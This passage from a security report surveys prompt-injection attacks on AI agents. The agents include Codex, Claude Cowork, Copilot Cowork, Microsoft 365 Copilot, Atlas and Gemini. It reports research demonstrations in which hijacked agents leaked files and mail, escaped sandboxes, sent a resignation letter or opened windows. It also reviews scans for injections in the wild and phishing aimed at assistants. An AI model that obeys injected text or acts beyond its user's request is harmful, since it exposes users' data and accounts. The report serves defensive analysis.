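The macOS app for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, automatically loaded images from outside servers, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did before EchoLeak, so a hijacked answer could carry data out. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), published on 6 July, lists API keys, source code and data from connected tools among the things an attacker could have taken. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 26.527.31326, which no longer loads such images. Itay Ravia, who wrote Aim Labs' account of EchoLeak a year earlier, is one of the two people credited with reporting the flaw.

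The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency scored the flaw at 6.5, or medium. According to the record, nobody had demonstrated a "direct" effect on the integrity or availability of data, and there was no known exploitation. Unlike a stolen email, which can only be read, a stolen API key may let the thief alter or delete whatever it opens, but the app's score doesn't include that indirect damage.

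An update called "Codex for Everything" extended Codex beyond coding to everyday office tasks, adding more than 90 plugins and features. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a user who asked Codex to sort through some emails. One contained hidden instructions, and Codex leaked the full contents of other emails, including legal correspondence and financial plans. PromptArmor reported this on 21 April 2026 and published on 21 May, by which time OpenAI had fixed it. This attack also used an image, but MITRE's record doesn't credit PromptArmor, so it is unclear whether both reports concern the same flaw.

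#### One flaw in four agents

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR published *Plugin4Shell*, which describes a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI install plugins, the add-ons that users get from online marketplaces. The flaw wasn't a prompt injection. A marketplace can review one version of a plugin and "pin" it, which means that agents should install only that version. All four agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code, and the agent would install it without any action by the user.

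The substituted code would run with the user's full access, so the attacker could reach everything a successful injection could reach, without needing a model to follow injected instructions. Even careful organisations were unprotected, because the flaw defeated the review they relied on.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as of 21 September, Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The fix is a small check in which the agent compares the code it received with the version it asked for and stops if they differ. Model makers have no equivalent check for injected text, because there is no reviewed version of a stranger's email to compare it with.

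AIR sells a plugin marketplace and says that its customers were safe. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which seems inconsistent with its own earlier experiment, in which it published a malicious skill (a package of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with programs included) and took control of more than 26,000 agents. That was also a supply chain attack, although it relied on people choosing to install something harmful, while Plugin4Shell could reach people who had installed something harmless.

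*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) concludes that companies should treat a coding agent as untrusted code that an adversary may be able to steer. This advice is sound for both hostile text and hostile programs, because an agent that reads skills and runs their scripts can be attacked through either.

### Office agents in a sandbox

Vendors often run model-written code in a sandbox because it may be dangerous. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer, and limits on its network connections are supposed to keep private data from leaving. But the agent needs the user's documents, and often their mail, to do useful work, so an attacker who takes over the agent may find valuable data already inside the sandbox.

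#### Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. It runs the model's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork by default allowed connections only to a list of approved sites, partly so that an injection couldn't send out the user's data.

Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an injected instruction could make it send a user's files to an attacker. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an analysis, Cowork sent the attacker a loan estimate that included financial figures and partial social security numbers, without asking the user for approval.

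PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also got the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a different test, where a user uploaded a hostile guide while building an AI tool. The better model may have made the attack harder, but data could still get out.

Anthropic knew about the weakness before Cowork existed. Rehberger had found it in Claude's environment for running code, and Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. PromptArmor complains that Anthropic acknowledged the flaw without repairing it, then built a product for ordinary office workers with the same flaw. Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine by 16 January, according to Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt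 Injection* (2026).

#### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's similarly named Copilot Cowork works with the user's permissions in Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and connected plugins. Its sandbox was supposed to block network access so that code the agent ran couldn't contact an untrusted server. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how an attacker could bypass that restriction and send commands to the sandbox from outside.

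The commands ran in the sandbox and the results went back to the attacker, who could then choose the next command. Once the network restriction had failed, little else protected the mailbox, because code in the sandbox could use the agent's connections to Outlook and SharePoint. The attacker could read emails, files and the chat history without breaking into either service.

PromptArmor's demonstration began with a malicious script in a skill that the user had found online, not with injected text. The company says a prompt injection could have exploited the same flaw. That is plausible because the agent can write and run code itself, but the demonstration doesn't show how often a model would have followed the injected instructions. PromptArmor reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it.

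Copilot Cowork had already had a different leak that spring. It could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems harmless. The approval rule was based on the recipient and didn't cover what could happen when the user opened the email. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how opening such a message could leak links that let an attacker download the user's files.

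#### ChatMate

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) reported on 6 August that a malicious document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot run code that escaped its sandbox. Copilot writes and runs small programs when a user asks it to analyse a spreadsheet or draw a chart. Microsoft runs these programs in a sandbox with no network access, which should keep them away from the internet and the machine hosting the sandbox. Lahav and colleagues at Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of a data security company, got code onto that machine and from there opened a live channel into the victim's Copilot session.

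With that channel, an outsider could type a request to the victim's Copilot, read the whole answer and decide what to ask next. EchoLeak's attacker had to write all the instructions in advance, without knowing what the mailbox contained. An attacker with a live channel could see a takeover mentioned in one email and then ask for the draft contract. The victim would only have to trigger the attack once.

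Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and ChatMate its first publicly documented case, but acknowledges that the claim is narrower than it sounds. Reprompt, an earlier attack by Varonis, already let a server choose new instructions based on Copilot's previous answers, but its published account didn't show a person holding an open conversation with the victim's assistant. Microsoft tracks the ChatMate flaw as CVE-2026-32193, which has a CVSS score of 8.8. The attacks on Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork only needed a way to communicate from inside the sandbox, whereas Lahav's team escaped it.

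### Agents that act in the user's name

An agent can also cause harm without leaking a file or running the attacker's code. Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode in which ChatGPT views pages, clicks and types as the user would. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 22 December 2025) describes an attack that made the agent resign from its user's job.

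In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker's email was already in the user's inbox when the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email during this task and, instead of writing the reply, followed the email's instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

OpenAI found the attack itself, using a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning to hijack browser agents. The model could test an injection on a simulated victim, examine the victim's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before its final attempt. Outside attackers don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do. The company says its attacking model can steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI used the new attacks to train a more resistant model, which it gave to all Atlas users along with stronger safeguards.

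The only data that left the user's account was a letter to a colleague, so a filter that looks for secrets being sent to unfamiliar servers would have found nothing. The letter came from the user's own account, and only the user knew it was false.

OpenAI advises users to give agents narrow instructions, because a broad request, such as dealing with the whole inbox, makes them easier to manipulate. But the user in the demonstration asked only for a draft of an out-of-office reply, which is already a narrow task, and the agent still strayed from it. OpenAI also says its agents should ask for confirmation before sending an email, but doesn't say whether this one did. Either the user approved a resignation letter or the safeguard failed. The post includes no success rate for the attack.

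#### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Nassi and Cohen, who had built the Morris II worm, studied Google's Gemini assistants with Or Yair. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios, most of which start with a calendar invitation or an email. The researchers tested the attacks only on their own accounts and in their own surroundings.

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini about the week's events, Gemini reads the title along with the rest of the calendar, and after the victim's next reply it follows the instructions. In the tests, Gemini deleted a meeting, turned on a boiler, opened the windows of an apartment, started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, and opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location.

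Google had tried to prevent a problem in one Gemini service from spreading to others. A central model, the orchestrator, assigned work to specialised agents for the calendar, email or home devices. Each agent had its own private context, and only the orchestrator could start another agent. But to answer the user, the calendar agent had to report meeting titles to the orchestrator. The attacker's text therefore reached the one component that could start all the other agents, and the attacker could use a flaw in how Gemini handled a calendar entry to open a window through the home-device agent.

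The attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar settings had to allow the invitation. Google lets users restrict automatic entries to known senders, but Nassi and colleagues point out that this wouldn't stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who may also have the strongest reasons to locate or film someone. The attacks that started other apps worked only on Android. Brodt and colleagues note that even when these conditions were met, asking about the calendar didn't guarantee that the injection would take effect.

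#### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard for assessing cyberattacks on cars. They rated each scenario's impact by its worst financial, operational, safety or privacy effect. For likelihood, they gave each scenario up to three points on each of six factors: equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the user's involvement. Higher numbers mean an easier attack. For nearly all the scenarios the average was

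(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which counts as "very likely" because it is above 2.4. They then estimated the risk again, assuming that Google had added five defences, such as confirmation for actions that involve outside data.

| Scenarios | Risk without the defences | Risk with the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
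| Offensive messages, boiler, lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper's summary says 73% of the threats were high to critical, but its list shows ten of fourteen, or 71%. Nassi and colleagues did not newly demonstrate every threat. They describe the worm as something attackers could build from the email theft, and for disinformation they rely on an earlier blog post.

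"Likelihood" is also a misleading word for this score. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeys the injection or how many people would want to open a victim's windows. The score shows that the attack took few resources and little skill, which Nassi and colleagues wanted to demonstrate to an industry that considered such attacks impractical.

The lower ratings are untested estimates. Nassi and colleagues assumed that getting past all five defences would take an AI expert several months and a cluster of powerful processors. That assumption reduces the average to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for an "unlikely" attack. One more point on any factor would raise it to 1.33, and all six "medium" risks would become "high". Måløy's experience with Word gives some reason to doubt the assumption. He got past Microsoft's first fix within a week by changing the wording,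 although Microsoft's defences were not the same five.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections. Google thanked the researchers in a statement but called their techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

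### What the user could notice

In all these cases the agent used access somebody had given it for legitimate work, and in most of them the user had just made a routine request. The user's chance of noticing the attack depended mainly on what the attacker wanted.

| Attack | What the user had done | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Worked on code that included hostile text | Commands that ran without the usual request for approval |
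| Codex, by email | Asked for help with emails | Perhaps an unexpected image; Codex didn't display the emails it was reviewing |
| Plugin4Shell | Installed a reviewed plugin | Nothing, since the agent reported the approved version |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for an analysis of some files | The command that sent the file, after expanding a line in the chat |
| Copilot Cowork | Asked for a comparison of two documents | The comparison, and a log entry for a skill the user had chosen |
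| ChatMate | Asked about a document | An attacker whom Lahav describes as "unseen" |
| Atlas | Asked for an out-of-office reply | A resignation letter, and no out-of-office reply |
| Gemini | Asked about upcoming events | A window opening or a video call starting |

An attacker who is stealing data has good reason to let the agent finish the user's task, because a normal answer doesn't arouse suspicion. In the Copilot Cowork demonstration, the victim received a full report on the two documents. Attacks with visible effects are harder to hide, but the user usually learns of them only after they have happened. Some effects are easy to undo, such as an opened window. A resignation letter is harder because the user has to explain it, and a video can't be taken back once a stranger has watched it.

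Anthropic told Cowork's users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to people who aren't programmers, and PromptArmor agreed. The evidence of the attack in Cowork was a command inside a collapsed line of the chat. A user would have had to open the line, read the command and realise that it was sending the file to somebody else's account. Even a user who spotted something wrong might not have been able to end the attack. In Copilot Cowork, clicking the stop button ended the agent's turn, but the attacker's program kept running in the background.

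## What attackers have done outside research demonstrations

The attacks on Copilot, Gemini, Rovo and Cowork were researchers' demonstrations. It is harder to establish what criminals have done, because reports of attacks "in the wild" often mix three kinds of evidence. The first is web pages that contain hostile instructions for AI systems, which are easy to find by scanning the web. The second is logs showing that an assistant read one of those pages, which are scarce. The third, scarcer still, is proof that the assistant obeyed and that somebody lost data, money or control of a machine as a result.

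### Instructions planted on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed count of prompt injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Reviewers discarded those in tutorials, news articles and sample code, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

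Much of the work of finding prompt injections on public web pages is sorting the matches. Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found that most of the text its first search picked up was harmless, often because it came from articles about prompt injection. Some pages are hard to classify. For example, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the report's examples, which is an instruction to a machine but clearly not an attack.

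Khodayari and colleagues also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which raised their total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by apparent aim, and the rows overlap because an injection can have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil or disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
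| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections appear to stem from a dispute between website owners and the companies that copy their pages to feed AI systems. Site operators placed 78% of them on their own sites. Only 13 were designed to extract information. Nine of those targeted the AI's system prompt (the developer's instructions), and the other four targeted secrets.

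People could not see 87% of the injections, but this doesn't necessarily indicate malice. About half of the total were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Where the Internet Archive had a copy of the page from a year earlier, about two thirds of the copies already contained an injection. That fits a standing notice to scrapers better than a criminal campaign, which probably wouldn't last that long.

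Google found a similar mixture of pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and some contained instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Most of these looked like the work of individuals experimenting. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

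In its scan, Google found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, the figure that news outlets repeated. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

#### Why Unit 42 was more alarmed

Unit 42 reached a more worrying conclusion in spring 2026, that web-based injection was "no longer merely theoretical" and that attackers were actively using it. Its evidence came from data that the company's own security products collect. It described twelve cases, including pages that tried to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

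Because Unit 42 could seldom see whether an injection had worked, it rated each one by what the attacker seemed to want. A hidden line on a website telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", even if no assistant with database access has ever visited the page. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the injections in Unit 42's telemetry. Khodayari and colleagues found that only 157 of the injections they collected, about 1%, tried to get an AI to run harmful commands. The two groups used different material and classified it differently, so neither percentage describes the web as a whole.

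The most clearly criminal of Unit 42's cases was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which it first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in actual use.

The security company Forcepoint found ten more injections on web pages. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it thought suggested "organized tooling rather than isolated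 experimentation".

The larger scan gives a reason to doubt that inference. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections. The most widespread template, found on 1,018 hosts, only asks an AI to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely. Shared wording shows that people copy from one another, for jokes and protests as well as for fraud.

By July there was better evidence of criminal intent. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious websites that impersonated legitimate services and contained instructions for AI agents. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam and another as a cryptocurrency service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's article of the same title. The attackers had also pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, a step that scraper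 notices and pranks don't need.

#### Would a model have obeyed?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, from plain text to the server's raw response, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

Small open models followed injected instructions in 4.2% of runs, and in 8% when they received plain text. Commercial models with undisclosed designs did so in 5 of 800 runs. Plain text was the most dangerous form, probably because it removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. It also removes headers and comments, so some injections presumably never reached the model in that form. The raw response produced the fewest successful injections, but it was often too long for the model to process, and those crashes aren't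 evidence of resistance. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

These rates measure how a model handles crude injected text while writing a summary. They can't be compared directly with the attack success rates from Gray Swan's competition, where people chose attacks because they worked. The models also had no tools, so an injection that told them to delete files could only have changed what they wrote.

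### Emails written for people and machines

An attacker can email an injection to a chosen mailbox, and many mailboxes now have an assistant that summarises new messages. An injection on a web page reaches an assistant only if the assistant visits that page.

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign that targeted both the person receiving the email and their AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that looked like ordinary internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. The message included a password-protected attachment and its password, along with hidden instructions that could make the assistant's summary present the email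 as genuine or urgent.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Such an attack needs no tool beyond the summary. As at bunq, the assistant would only make the fraud more believable, and a person would still have to complete it.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar campaign that the security company Sublime Security observed two weeks later, on 22 October. The emails carried invoices for around $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company, added a forged reply chain and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The emails also contained invisible text addressed to any AI agent that might read them.

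If a financial controller had paid one of these invoices, it would be very difficult to tell whether the injection had helped, because the visible part of the email is a standard fraud that worked long before AI assistants existed. An investigator would need a record of what the assistant had told the controller.

#### Most hostile emails had a different target

Barracuda's and Sublime's autumn cases seem to be unusual. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing were attempts to trick AI security tools into passing a malicious email. Such an attack targets the filter that guards the mailbox. If it works, a phishing email gets through, but the attacker has not taken over the user's assistant.

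Some of these emails hardly count as prompt injection. Sublime Security describes an example in which the attacker pasted hidden text from a harmless newsletter into a phishing email. The text contained no instructions and was meant to make the email resemble mail that filters had accepted before. Sublime says that whether this works "depends", and its own filter caught the email because of other signs, such as urgent language and a first-time sender. A researcher named Wescott told IT Brew about seeing "a few dozen" unique cases of this trick in one week, but added, "We did not see it work."

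Vendors use the same terms differently, which makes their counts harder to compare. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" injection for hidden text that misleads a security filter, and "direct" injection for an email that tries to make an agent act. Most researchers would call both indirect, since neither attacker types into the system. Adding up different companies' figures for "indirect prompt injection" may therefore combine attacks on spam filters with attacks on assistants.

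### Companies that ask to be remembered

Ordinary businesses have tried to influence assistants too. In its February 2026 study, Microsoft examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. It found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies was a security vendor.

The links were usually behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already written. The prompt contained a request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store in its memory. Free tools produce these buttons, and the toolmakers market them as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

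Microsoft emphasises that every case involved a real company and none involved hackers or scammers. But the technique is the same one Varonis used in its one-click attacks.

Microsoft counted prompts but did not show that they affected users. Its post does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note, or whether any recommendation changed. People may not open a link in an email, and even if they do, the request may only fill in the text box and wait for them to press Enter. Microsoft describes the prompts both as filling the box and as running automatically, probably because assistants handle them differently.

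The post shows a saved note in an assistant's memory, but the website in that example is fictional. The finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after a biased recommendation and the business owner ruined by cryptocurrency are also fictional. Microsoft acknowledges that the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. It warns that "your AI assistant may already be compromised", which is possible, but the study doesn't measure how likely it is. A direct test would compare the same assistant's recommendations with and without the saved note.

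### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell injection as a service. In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that people in closed criminal forums were developing, refining and advertising tools for indirect injection. Some of the advertised methods used calendar invitations, which Nassi and colleagues had tried against Gemini in 2025, and others used malicious advertisements.

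Tools that create hostile emails and PDF files started at about $150 a month, according to Underhill (2026) in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF meant to make an agent find a user's spreadsheets and send them out. Several of the techniques were still experimental, and Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

An advertisement on a criminal forum shows that the seller expects customers, but it is weak evidence that the product works, because sellers have good reason to exaggerate. Even mediocre tools sold by subscription would matter, because buyers would no longer need to understand language models. Google attributed the lack of serious attacks partly to the effort involved, since criminals had regarded injection as exotic and difficult, and it expected attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

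### The Cline compromise

The best-known candidate for confirmed harm is the compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The tool still worked, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Irarrázaval used for his email challenge. The release stayed available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

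The attacker probably used prompt injection at an earlier step. Cline had an AI agent that sorted new GitHub issues, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. On 9 February, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly described how text in an issue's title could make that agent run code, and how an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline disabled the vulnerable process, but a token that could publish releases remained valid. The unauthorised release came eight days after Khan's disclosure.

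Khan believes that someone else found his test of the technique and used it against Cline. The timing and the stolen token fit that account, though outsiders can't check every step between a malicious GitHub issue and the theft. Meged's demonstration at Black Hat later that year, in which a GitHub issue led to stolen credentials at Anthropic, shows that this kind of attack is practical.

The number of affected machines is uncertain too. One computer can download a package several times, as automated build systems routinely do, so 4,000 downloads could mean far fewer than 4,000 machines. The damage seems to have been slight for an attack with this much reach, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and installing it doesn't by itself steal anything. An attacker who could publish a new version of Cline could have put a password stealer in it instead.

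Users suffered real but limited harm, since they received software they hadn't asked for, but their own assistants had not followed any hostile text. If Khan is right, the injection worked on an agent that belonged to Cline's maker, and a conventional supply chain attack then delivered the unwanted software. Cline therefore differs from EchoLeak.

### How much the lack of confirmed thefts means

Each of these studies covers only the material its authors could see. Google's archive leaves out most social media, Barracuda and Sublime see their customers' email, and Proofpoint saw posts on certain forums. The companies that run the assistants can see more of an attack, because their systems process both the hostile text and the tool calls that follow it, but they also have the most to lose by announcing that an attack succeeded.

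The web scans search for well-known phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, which biases them towards clumsy attacks. EchoLeak's email avoided such phrases and read like a request to a colleague, so these scans would probably have missed it. Google and Khodayari et al. both acknowledge that their methods can miss injections, so their counts are lower bounds.

A successful injection may also leave little evidence, so a company whose contract reaches a competitor may never suspect the assistant. EchoLeak kept the hostile email off Copilot's list of sources, ShadowLeak sent data out from OpenAI's servers, and Copilot's audit log didn't record memory changes until some time in spring 2026.

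On the other hand, security companies gain customers when the threat looks serious. Palo Alto Networks lists products that protect against injection near the top of Unit 42's report, and Sublime's page on the subject invites readers to book a demonstration. Their less alarming findings, such as Unit 42's admission about ad checkers and Sublime's observation that most injections were aimed at filters, therefore deserve extra weight. Google's interest is mixed, since it sells both security services and an assistant that people need to trust.

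A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against many thefts than against a few. If each successful theft independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, ten thefts would all stay hidden about 90% of the time, so a lack of reports would be almost no evidence against them. Five hundred thefts would all stay hidden less than 1% of the time. The 1% is invented, and a careful attacker who chose a few valuable victims could make it much smaller. Thefts by the same method are also not independent. Discovering one can lead investigators to the rest, but a well-hidden method could conceal hundreds.

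## Why merging chat, code and agents in one application gives a flaw more reach

Most of the flaws researchers found were in products with one main job. EchoLeak was in an office assistant, Meged attacked coding agents, and the agent that sent the resignation letter worked in a browser. During 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each began combining these jobs in one application, often called a super app. The worry is that a hostile email that once reached only a mail assistant could now also reach tools that run code or work while the user is away.

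Whether merging chat, code and agents gives a flaw more reach depends on what they share. Products in one application can still have separate files, memories and permissions, and apps from different companies can have access to the same mailbox.

### What each company has merged

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a Copilot super app in June 2026, and the company launched it on 25 September. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) describes its three sections. Home combines ordinary chat with Cowork, the agent for longer tasks. Code lets office workers build small programs by describing them. Autopilot is an always-on cloud agent that users give a name, a role and a goal. The app also includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

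Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, reported that at launch most of the new features went to an early-test programme and that Autopilot would have a more restricted trial. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, reported that by 17 November Home and the Office features were generally available and Code was due "in the coming weeks". Autopilot had only begun to reach customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

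OpenAI is further along in merging its products. The company had been working publicly on a desktop super app since March, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (2026). On 9 July it released a desktop app that contains ChatGPT, Codex, a browser and a new agent called ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes Work as an agent with Codex technology built in, which can act across a user's apps and files for hours. OpenAI also began to retire Atlas, its separate browser, with a target date of 9 August. Its reasons for the merger were commercial. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, quotes an internal memo by Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications: "Fragmentation has been slowing us down".

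Anthropic has merged its products in smaller steps. Its desktop app had separate modes for chat, Cowork and Code. According to Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app*, Cowork and Code ran on the same engine, but Cowork could reach only the folders a user shared, while Code could reach the whole file system and use a command line. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that chat and Cowork got a shared home on 7 July 2026 and a shared memory on 25 August. On 16 September, Anthropic began to roll out a version in which the user no longer picks a mode. In that version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, every conversation "starts as a chat" and uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them. Companies get this version only where the feature is turned on.

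OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* and Anthropic's help page *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* list what the parts of those products have in common.

| Application | What the parts share | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | One text box for Chat and Cowork; search across the user's work data | Code's sandbox; Autopilot's identity, memory and workspace |
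| ChatGPT | Projects and a list of recent chats, for Chat and Work; one plugin directory | Codex's history; administrators' permissions for Work in the cloud, Work on the computer, and Codex |
| Claude | Projects, finished documents, history and memory, for chat and Cowork | Claude Code's memory; Cowork sessions on the user's own computer, which don't use memory |

None of the three has pooled everything, and the companies have kept coding the most separate. Access also depends on where the assistant runs. ChatGPT Work can't directly open files on a user's computer when it runs on the web or a phone, and a Claude session in the cloud can reach them only while the desktop app is open and connected. So an attacker who hijacks one conversation in a super app doesn't automatically gain all of the app's abilities.

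### Who makes the argument

Few people have explained why merging would be dangerous. In July The Next Web mentioned Måløy's Word worm alongside the coming Copilot super app and called the timing "awkward", but it didn't explain how the app would make such a worm worse. eWeek's *OpenAI Codex Superapp Raises Enterprise Security Questions* (2026) had stated the idea clearly in June. It argued that prompt injection becomes more dangerous as an agent gains access to files, plugins, login details and other apps in which it can act, but it offered no measurements to support this.

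The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* similarly argues that a system that can act and also knows months of context about its user is "a larger object than either half was". Constantin reports that even Microsoft's Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, has said that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". But Andreou was speaking about agents in general, not about putting them in the same app as chat.

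To steal data, an attacker needs a way in, something private to take, and a way to send it out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Separate products may each lack one of these, but merging them can put all three in one application.

### Counting the possible paths

A small calculation shows the effect. Imagine three products with the following features:

- a chat assistant that reads web pages and uploaded files, has no access to private data, and can open web addresses;
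- an office assistant that reads incoming email and shared documents, can search the user's mail, files and calendar, and can't contact the outside world;
- a coding agent that reads public bug reports, works only on public code, and can send data out by running a command or publishing a change.

Each path for stealing data combines one entry point, one private source and one outward action, so the number of paths is the three counts multiplied together.

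| Set-up | Entry points | Private sources | Outward actions | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Office | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chat and code merged | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Chat and office merged | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Office and code merged | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| All three merged, no barriers | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| All three merged, no outward action after reading private data | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

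The chat, code and agent products have no path for data theft when separate, but 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 when combined, 15 of which exist only when all three are joined. For example, a bug report could make the agent read the user's mail and then open a web address that contains it. The last row shows that merging the products doesn't have to create these paths. If the software blocks every outward action once the agent has read private data, the count returns to zero, and the app keeps all its features until the agent reads that data.

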